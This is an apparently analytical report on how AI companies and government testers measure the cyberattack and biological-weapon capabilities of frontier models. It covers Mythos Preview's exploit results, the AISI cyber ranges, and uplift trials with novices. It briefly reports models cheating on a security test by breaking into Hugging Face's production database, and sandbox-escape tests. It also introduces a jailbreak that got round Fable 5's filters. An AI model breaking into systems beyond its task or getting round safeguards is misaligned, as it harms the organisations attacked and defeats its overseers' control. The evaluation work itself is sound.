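Discarding every cheated run would be a mistake, though. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, OpenAI's models cheated on a security test in July 2026 by breaking into Hugging Face, where they reached the production database. The score from such a run doesn't measure how well the models can do the exercise, but the break-in is direct evidence of what they could do to a real company, without the simplifications of a cyber range.

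Developers also choose which results to display. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by the Anthropic team that tested the model, adds that this was one of a thousand runs and that nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. Together the runs cost nearly $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, which is serious but much less so than taking control of it. The team also highlighted a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which by its own account was not critical and which would be hard to exploit.

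A developer may also spend far more on running its new model than anyone spent on running the old ones. If a company searches a thousand software projects with a new model but never searched them with its predecessor, the number of flaws it finds reflects both the model's ability and the budget.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the alternative, in which eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

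The company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities." It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model could also exploit such flaws in all of these systems when a user told it to. They reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for a way to take control of a system remotely and found a complete, working attack the next morning.

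Anthropic's safety policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, did not require the restriction, as the system card states. The company instead relied on its own judgement of the risk, based largely on what its staff had seen the model do.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws had not been fixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its findings. A hash works like a fingerprint of a document. Readers can later use it to confirm that Anthropic had the document in April, but not to judge whether the flaw is as serious as Anthropic believed.

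The early checks overstated how often the model rated severity correctly. In April, outside experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 covered a much larger sample, 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, found that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. The two samples may differ in makeup, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even at the lower rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws that the model had rated high or critical would deserve the rating, so the claim of "thousands" still held.

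### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Finding a flaw means noticing a weakness in software, such as code that lets an outsider corrupt the computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out the exact inputs that let an attacker use the weakness, for example to run their own program. An attacker needs to do both, but a defender can often fix a flaw that nobody has learned to exploit. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills, and the evidence for the two claims is very different.

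The most thorough outside review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. On that trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits would have arrived around November 2026.

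The individual tests point the same way, although each leaves something out.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 working exploits in several hundred attempts | 181 working exploits | No browser sandbox |
| Open-source programs, one run at each of about 7,000 entry points | No full takeover of a program | 10 full takeovers | Anthropic's own test |
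| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | None | 21 | Success is like controlling one browser tab |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | 15 | 157 | Standard protections off; two-hour limit |

The Firefox result looks the most dramatic and requires the most careful interpretation. In a formal version of the test with 250 trials, almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, so the number of successes mostly reflects how reliably the model exploits those two. When Anthropic removed them and reran the test, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across the tests, it used four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and that unreliably. This is still a clear advance, though it sounds much less dramatic than 181 successes against 2.

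ExploitBench is stronger evidence because its designers work at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, and because the standard protections were on. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, but the designers checked the results and transcripts. Mythos Preview carried out a method of attack that had no public description and that one of the designers and another expert had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex.

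Epoch AI had no comparable test for finding flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at the high- and critical-severity flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million of credits and a great deal of attention from security teams. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large body of code.

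Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a software library whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and raised four false positives. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems at a more advanced level than those earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that older models were already very good at finding flaws. But curl is a single project, and it may have had few flaws left to find.

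Mozilla's experience supports Anthropic more. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, after finding 22 in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*. But the searches covered different versions of the browser, and the comparison doesn't show whether Mozilla spent the same on each.

Anthropic's test on open-source programs comes closer to a fair comparison, because each model got one run at each entry point. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, more than double Opus 4.6's total. It reached the highest level, full control of the program, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did. Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are hard to separate in this test, but the results fit Epoch AI's conclusion that the improvement was much clearer in exploitation.

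Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it reports fewer false positives and better judges which flaws matter. The curl result fits this poorly because four of the five reports were wrong, although the maintainers remarked on how few false positives there were. If the advantage is real, it is useful because people have to check each report before anyone can fix the flaw. According to the May update, maintainers were so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

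### Why GPT‑5.5 looked equal

Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview couldn't be so dangerous, because GPT‑5.5 matched it on many tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. The models' reported scores were indeed close. On AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, GPT‑5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to gentic.news, though AISI's own April report had given Mythos Preview 73%. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. For GPT‑5.5, gentic.news gives 2 of 10 and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives 3 of 10.

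Part of the explanation is that there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had an early checkpoint, a copy saved before training finished, while Project Glasswing's partners received a stronger version in April. Epoch AI finds that the early checkpoint was very close to GPT‑5.5. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it in May. It also completed Cooling Tower, the simulated network with industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed Cooling Tower, including the early checkpoint. With only ten attempts, two equally good models would show a gap of 6 to 3 by chance fairly often, so these results alone would not prove that the newer version was better.

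Tests that were too easy also hid the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, in all ten trials, so a better model couldn't have scored higher. On many of the tests in the first comparisons with GPT‑5.5, scores were also close to the maximum, and some of those tests have faulty questions that put the highest achievable score below 100%. The gap became visible only when ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out.

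A saturated test can support either side of the argument over whether a model's danger was exaggerated. A near-perfect score makes a model look as if it could do anything, but if a rival also has a near-perfect score, the new model looks no better than the rival.

### The case against the alarm, and the case for it

AISI drew a narrower conclusion from its April tests than Anthropic had drawn from its own. It said Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them, but it didn't know whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The early checkpoint had completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The system card similarly reports that, in a more demanding test of escaping from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), the model found no new exploits when the sandbox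 was properly configured and up to date.

The earliest sceptics objected mainly to the lack of outside checks. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes a friend in cybersecurity who didn't doubt some of the results but found the test conditions and the role of human helpers unclear. Marcus suspected that the danger was smaller than Anthropic suggested, but praised the company for holding the model back. Carlini and colleagues describe their method: a short prompt, an isolated copy of the software, many parallel runs, and a final run to filter out minor findings. They say the model found almost all the flaws without human help after the first prompt, but in April readers couldn't check most of this account.

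James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, makes a stronger objection, which would hold even if all of Anthropic's results were correct. He argues that Russia, China, the United States and a few other states have probably had abilities similar to Mythos Preview's for years, at higher cost, and that advanced criminal groups probably have some of these abilities too. In his view, both already succeed so often that a tool like it would add little. He also sees part of the alarm as a publicity campaign to shape regulation in Anthropic's favour.

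This argument about the baseline is persuasive for the leading states. But Lewis expects a third group, the countries and criminals who lack skilled hackers, to benefit most, and predicts a surge in cybercrime. A general release would give this group capabilities it doesn't already have. Lewis's argument therefore counts against claims of an existential threat, which Lewis rejects, but much less against temporarily withholding the model from the public.

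Rob Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* gives the best short defence of the alarm, which Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, had helped to spread in April. He argues that if older models or GPT‑5.5 could do the same things, the world should worry more, because dangerous abilities are spreading faster. The absence of visible disasters proves little, since safeguards may be working, attackers may be slow to adapt and most break-ins stay hidden.

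Wiblin is right about what defenders should do, because a company has to fix its software whichever model can attack it. His argument works less well for a release decision, where only the marginal risk counts. How far ahead Mythos Preview was therefore matters a great deal for Anthropic's choice, and its lead in exploitation is the strongest support for the restriction.

Wiblin also withdrew the claim, made in April, that Mythos Preview was "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth." Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. A model may find serious flaws in every major system and still be unable to combine enough of them to get in. Only the best state-level attackers have broken into Apple's phones, for example.

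The claim about exploits held up best among the alarming ones. Anthropic's own tests, two new academic ones and Epoch AI's index all show a large advance. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, but GPT‑6 Astra arrived sooner, in September. Mythos Preview was also very good at finding flaws, but nobody has shown that it was much better than older models on the same budget. The broadest claim, that no computer was safe any more, was exaggerated and came more from commentators than from Anthropic's technical reports.

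By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was describing a danger close to the narrower version. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He attributed this to attackers' new ability to exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale, rather than to new kinds of attack created by AI.

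### The December 2026 test and its setup error

AISI had said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy, and it spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with three separately administered groups of Windows machines, automated protection on its computers and no deliberately planted way in. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, without a login. It has to obtain the password hash for the research network's main administrator account. An attacker can use this hash much like the password itself.

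Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had succeeded in every completed run. GPT‑6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 and GPT‑6 Astra in 11 of 11, while GPT‑5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT‑6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

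A misconfigured router in the test let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise" (quoted in Vishal Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

Other conditions made the task easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching. For technical reasons, it had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets. The software lacked security updates from September onwards, and the network had none of the cloud services that most organisations use.

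AISI nevertheless judged that both models' behaviour supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, according to a Romanian report, cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. The models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. OpenAI explains that a model can qualify as Critical either by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second route.

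A flaw in a test matters if it could have produced the result by itself, or if the conclusion depends on the step that the flaw removed. The router error probably did not produce the result by itself, because GPT‑5.6 Sol, a slightly older model, attacked the same range and never succeeded, even with the extra access. The comparison between Sol and the two Astra models is therefore still valid.

The claim that the models can attack a hardened company from start to finish is less well supported, because the error removed the start of the attack. Irregular, an evaluation company that also tested GPT‑6 Astra, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's result supports the Critical rating but would not have been enough to establish it alone. It didn't have to be, since OpenAI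 had already reached that conclusion about GPT‑6 Astra from its own evaluations in September.

The missing security staff probably matter more than the router when judging the danger to real companies. Attackers can often get their first foothold by tricking an employee or buying a stolen password, but they can't remove a company's security team. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

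AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. That will measure the step that the router error let models skip. To learn whether a model can also outpace people trying to stop it, AISI would need a range with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which it described as future work in April.

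## What do biology studies show when AI help is compared with no AI help?

Testers can let a model attack a simulated company network, but nobody can ethically rehearse a biological attack. Developers therefore mostly give models written biology exams, and only occasionally test what people can do with a model's help. Exam results suggest much more danger than the results of most trials with people.

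### What a biology exam measures

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions are about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. In the original results, reported in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. Scores have since risen. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 openly published models on the text-only questions of a newer version. The best model scored 56.4% and the experts scored 21.1%. On a related exam about human pathogens, all 13 models beat the experts' benchmark of 31%.

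The experts' scores are low partly because the marking is harsh. Each question lists four to ten statements, and test-takers get credit only if they choose every correct statement and no incorrect one. Virologists who fail four out of five of these questions still run working laboratories, so the exam must leave out much of what makes them good at their jobs. Doubling their score doesn't show that a model has twice their laboratory skill, let alone that it can pass that skill on to a beginner.

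Much of the skill is tacit: people learn it by doing and find it hard to put into words. Examples are keeping a cell culture free of contamination and recognising unhealthy cells by eye. The exams also use questions that experts wrote in technical language. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a novice may not know what to ask, may miss a wrong answer or may not think of the right follow-up question.

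An exam can still provide reassurance if a model fails it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify* that this holds only if passing the exam is necessary for succeeding at the dangerous task. A model that fails such an exam can't do the task, but one that passes may still lack something else the task requires. Since leading models now beat experts on most of these exams, developers can rarely use them to rule out danger.

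### Why a trial needs a comparison group

A novice's success with a model's help doesn't show that the model made the difference. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 69% of the novices with AI grew human cells through three rounds of transfer to fresh containers, but so did 55% of the novices without AI. Experts had expected the task to be hard for beginners, so the 69% figure would sound alarming without that comparison. The model accounted for at most the difference of about 14 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

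The comparison group should have whatever a real person would use if the model didn't exist. Anthropic gives this group internet access because it considers the internet the most easily accessible alternative.

### The first trials and the problem of small numbers

In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Some had GPT‑4 and the internet, others only the internet, and graders scored their written answers to tasks about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT‑4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The differences were not statistically significant once OpenAI had corrected for making many comparisons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, sum up the result as "at most mild uplift". (CBRN stands for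 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a similar study the same year. It randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts' ratings of the plans' viability did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). The models dated from the summer of 2023.

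A result that isn't significant is one that chance could easily have produced, but the true effect may still be large. Suppose 4 of 50 novices succeed with a model and 2 of 50 succeed without it. The success rates are 8% and 4%, so the ratio is 2, and a headline could say that AI doubles a novice's chances. The usual 95% interval for such a ratio is calculated on its logarithm:

ln 2 ± 1.96 × √(1/4 − 1/50 + 1/2 − 1/50) = 0.69 ± 1.65.

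Converted back, the interval runs from about 0.4 to about 10. The data are compatible with the model cutting a novice's chances of success by more than half or multiplying them by ten, so the trial supports neither alarm nor reassurance. The interval is wide because so few people succeeded, which makes the terms 1/4 and 1/2 most of the sum under the square root.

If a model raises the success rate from 4% to 8%, a trial needs about 550 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With 50 per group, the chance is below 15%, so the trial will probably find no statistically significant difference. A developer who treats that result as proof of safety is relying on what the first section called an insensitive test.

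### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as having done such a trial.

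People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. According to Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic published these ratios without a statistical test. Each group was so small that one or two unusually good plans could have changed either ratio considerably.

Expert testers also probed the models. According to the system card, as quoted by The Stack, they noted "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway" with Opus 4, but both models made critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding.

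Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4. It did not claim to have shown that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and that its policy let it use a higher standard "than we are sure is needed". It might remove or adjust the protections, it said, if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began building the safeguards while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still did not need them.

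A few weeks later, Epoch AI released the most detailed outside assessment, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), which looked at what eight companies had published. Multiple-choice and similar exams made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the public exams were close to saturation, and Ho and Berg found no biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

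Ho and Berg found the other tests hard to interpret because the companies disclosed so little. In Anthropic's trial, for example, the control group scored 25%, and Anthropic had said that a fivefold uplift would indicate significant additional risk. Five times 25% is 125%, so if scores could not exceed 100%, no model could have reached that threshold. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so readers can't tell whether the threshold made sense. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy keeps dangerous details from attackers, but they doubt that this explains omissions like this one. They also note that companies have an incentive to test too little, since a worrying result means more safeguards and more delay.

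Some people doubt that language models add much biological risk, because the written tests don't measure manual skill and because an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg think both objections have some force but don't rule out the risk. For instance, virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and many people already have access to laboratories.

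They concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was nevertheless "largely justified" in activating the safeguards. These judgements are consistent because, under the decision rule from the first section, a restriction can be worthwhile at a low probability of danger if the possible harm is enormous and the restriction burdens users little. Anthropic says it aimed the filters narrowly, at extended help with making such weapons, so most users lost nothing. The same evidence would have been a much weaker reason for withholding Opus 4 altogether. It is also unclear when Anthropic could remove the filters, because a trial with 8 to 10 people per group can hardly rule out an uplift that matters.

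### Novices in a real laboratory

A much larger trial tested Opus 4 itself, along with other models, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. It gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The developers' safety filters were off. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes those three companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

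The participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers told participants the goals but not the methods, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

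The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Like the invented example, this trial had too few successes. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates the team observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone had put the probability of a doubling at 30% beforehand, with no effect as the only alternative. By Bayes' rule, learning that the result wasn't significant should lower that probability to about 22%. Learning the exact counts, which were slightly worse with AI, should lower it to about 15%. That is a meaningful drop, but a doubling remains quite possible.

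Other results favoured the AI group. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful figure, because it makes a very large benefit unlikely for these novices and these models.

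The participants' records help explain why the exam scores did not carry over. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling pieces of DNA. People with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right items. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a technique. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less confident in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

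An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), started from the premise that an untrained person usually lacks skill more than knowledge. Five employees without laboratory experience had an AI model and five had only the internet. The AI group tended to do better, but ten people are far too few to show whether the model helped.

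### The same kind of novice at a computer

A study that appeared in the same month as Active Site's seems to contradict it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and experts without AI scored 22.2%. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four exams with expert scores.

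With AI help, novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure and is therefore larger than the ratio of the success rates. The effect is still large, and the interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1, the value that would indicate no effect.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a novice with a model can answer hard questions, while Active Site tested whether a model's answers help someone who has to do the work by hand. The models Zhang and colleagues tested could already answer many of the questions alone, and they often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology exam, the models alone scored 49%, and novices using them scored 25%.

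One exception in the computer study shows how much the measured benefit of AI depends on the comparison group. In a long virology design task, the researchers gave the novices the key scientific paper, and those without AI scored 58%, compared with 53% for those with AI. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed most of AI's advantage, because finding it is a large part of what a model would have done. Some refusals by the models and an accidental omission from the participants' instructions may also have affected the result.

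### Newer models and different baselines

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran the largest planning trial, with 527 participants. About 140 worked on biology, and all of these had to have at least a little training in a relevant science. One group planned with a search engine, another used an unreleased Amazon model, and the third planned first without the model and then with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

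In biology, the experts judged that 19% of the plans written with the model contained expert-quality instruction. This exceeded Amazon's warning level of 10%, and a test without a comparison group might have stopped at that result. But the plans were not materially better than those written by people who used a search engine. In the radiological part of the trial, Amazon did find material uplift. It changed the model's training and filters, and reports that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

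Amazon's standard for "material" uplift is strict. The improvement must be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, cover at least a tenth of the scale, and appear both when people write a new plan and when they revise an old one. A model that helped a great deal with new plans but not at all with old ones would not meet this standard. The biology result is therefore good evidence against a large, general benefit from the tested model but weaker evidence against a narrower one.

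Reflection AI, which released the weights of its Beam model in November 2026, used a different baseline. It compared ten novices using Beam with ten using Kimi K3, another openly published model. Each had five hours to write a plan for a laboratory task, and an expert scored it. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

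Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The many scores of zero support this for most people in so short a time, since a model can't have raised a score that is still zero. The person who scored 56 may be an exception. If one user in twenty can get that far, the average score is the wrong measure of risk, because a released model may have millions of users and an attack needs only one who succeeds. But the study had no group without AI, so nobody can tell whether this person would have done just as well with a search engine.

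The comparison with Kimi K3 is meant to test a narrower question, whether Beam adds to the danger from models that anyone can already download. That is a reasonable question for a release decision, but ten people per group are too few to answer it. And if every developer compares its model only with the last one released, no trial will measure how much help all the models now give.

Anthropic's more recent trials suggest larger effects for people with training. In the trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote virology protocols. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card, reports average scores from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the best condition with Mythos Preview. People using the model made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The trial tested only written protocols, and even the best were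 not fully workable.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet | Accuracy on biology problems | About 17% with AI, 5% without |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet | Scores for written answers | Small gains, not significant |
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet | Viability of a written plan | No significant difference |
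| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Internet | Score for a written plan | 2.53 times the control score with Opus 4 |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology part | About 140 people with some training | Search engine | Expert ratings of a written plan | No material uplift |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Another AI model | Score for a written plan | 17 of 20 scored zero |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet | Completing three laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

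The benefit of AI help is clearest for answering questions, mixed for writing plans and too small to detect for laboratory work. Differences in the studies' models, participants and sample sizes may explain some of this pattern.

### Did missing baselines inflate the fear?

Critics can argue that companies spent 2025 issuing warnings based on exam scores without knowing what novices could do unaided or how much a model would add. The forecasts for Active Site's trial support this argument. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected about 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated how well novices would do without AI, and overestimated the model's help even more. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates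 of the current risk somewhat.

A large effect in the laboratory might translate into a smaller one in the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw Active Site's results and each other's forecasts.

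The main reply to null results is that they go out of date. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those tested. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through a demanding procedure with a live virus, although this alone doesn't show how the user would do without a model's help.

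Righetti adds that a trial may understate what the tested models could do, because it measures the participants' skill with AI as well as the AI. For example, four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their experiment. Ho and Berg had similarly warned before the trial that real attackers might be more determined and have more time than volunteers. But they also warned that a trial could overstate the risk if it supplied a working laboratory, as Active Site's did, because this removes an obstacle that most attackers would face.

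The two sides also disagree about whom to test. Gupta and colleagues exclude highly trained people because such people could already plan an attack without a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, since they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, though neither gain was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, trials with novices will detect the risk late. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects these trials to be much harder to run.

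The critics have the stronger case about novices using mid-2025 models, because exam scores made those models look more useful to beginners than they proved to be in the lab. Those who call the results stale are right that this finding can't show that a model released a year later is safe. But an outdated null result leaves the newer model's risk uncertain and doesn't show that the model is dangerous. That uncertainty can justify inexpensive precautions and another trial, but it is a poor basis for claiming that AI already enables novices to make biological weapons.

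New trials are affordable by the industry's standards. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti compares with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used biology exam. Time is the greater obstacle, because a developer usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months and relying on exams in between, but only where a developer can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result. That condition excludes models like Beam, whose weights are already public. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

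## How did one jailbreak report take Claude Fable 5 off the market?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, because researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of the model's safeguards. The government had to judge how much the model would help hackers beyond the tools they already had, and it gave itself about a day.

### From the release to the shutdown

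On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters that passed requests about hacking or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the hacking filter to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, a user who gets slightly past the filter should still receive only harmless or borderline help.

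The government knew about the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards by the company, the US government, AISI and private testers. None of these testers found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said the government had approved the release. Another source, in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, said only that officials had not objected.

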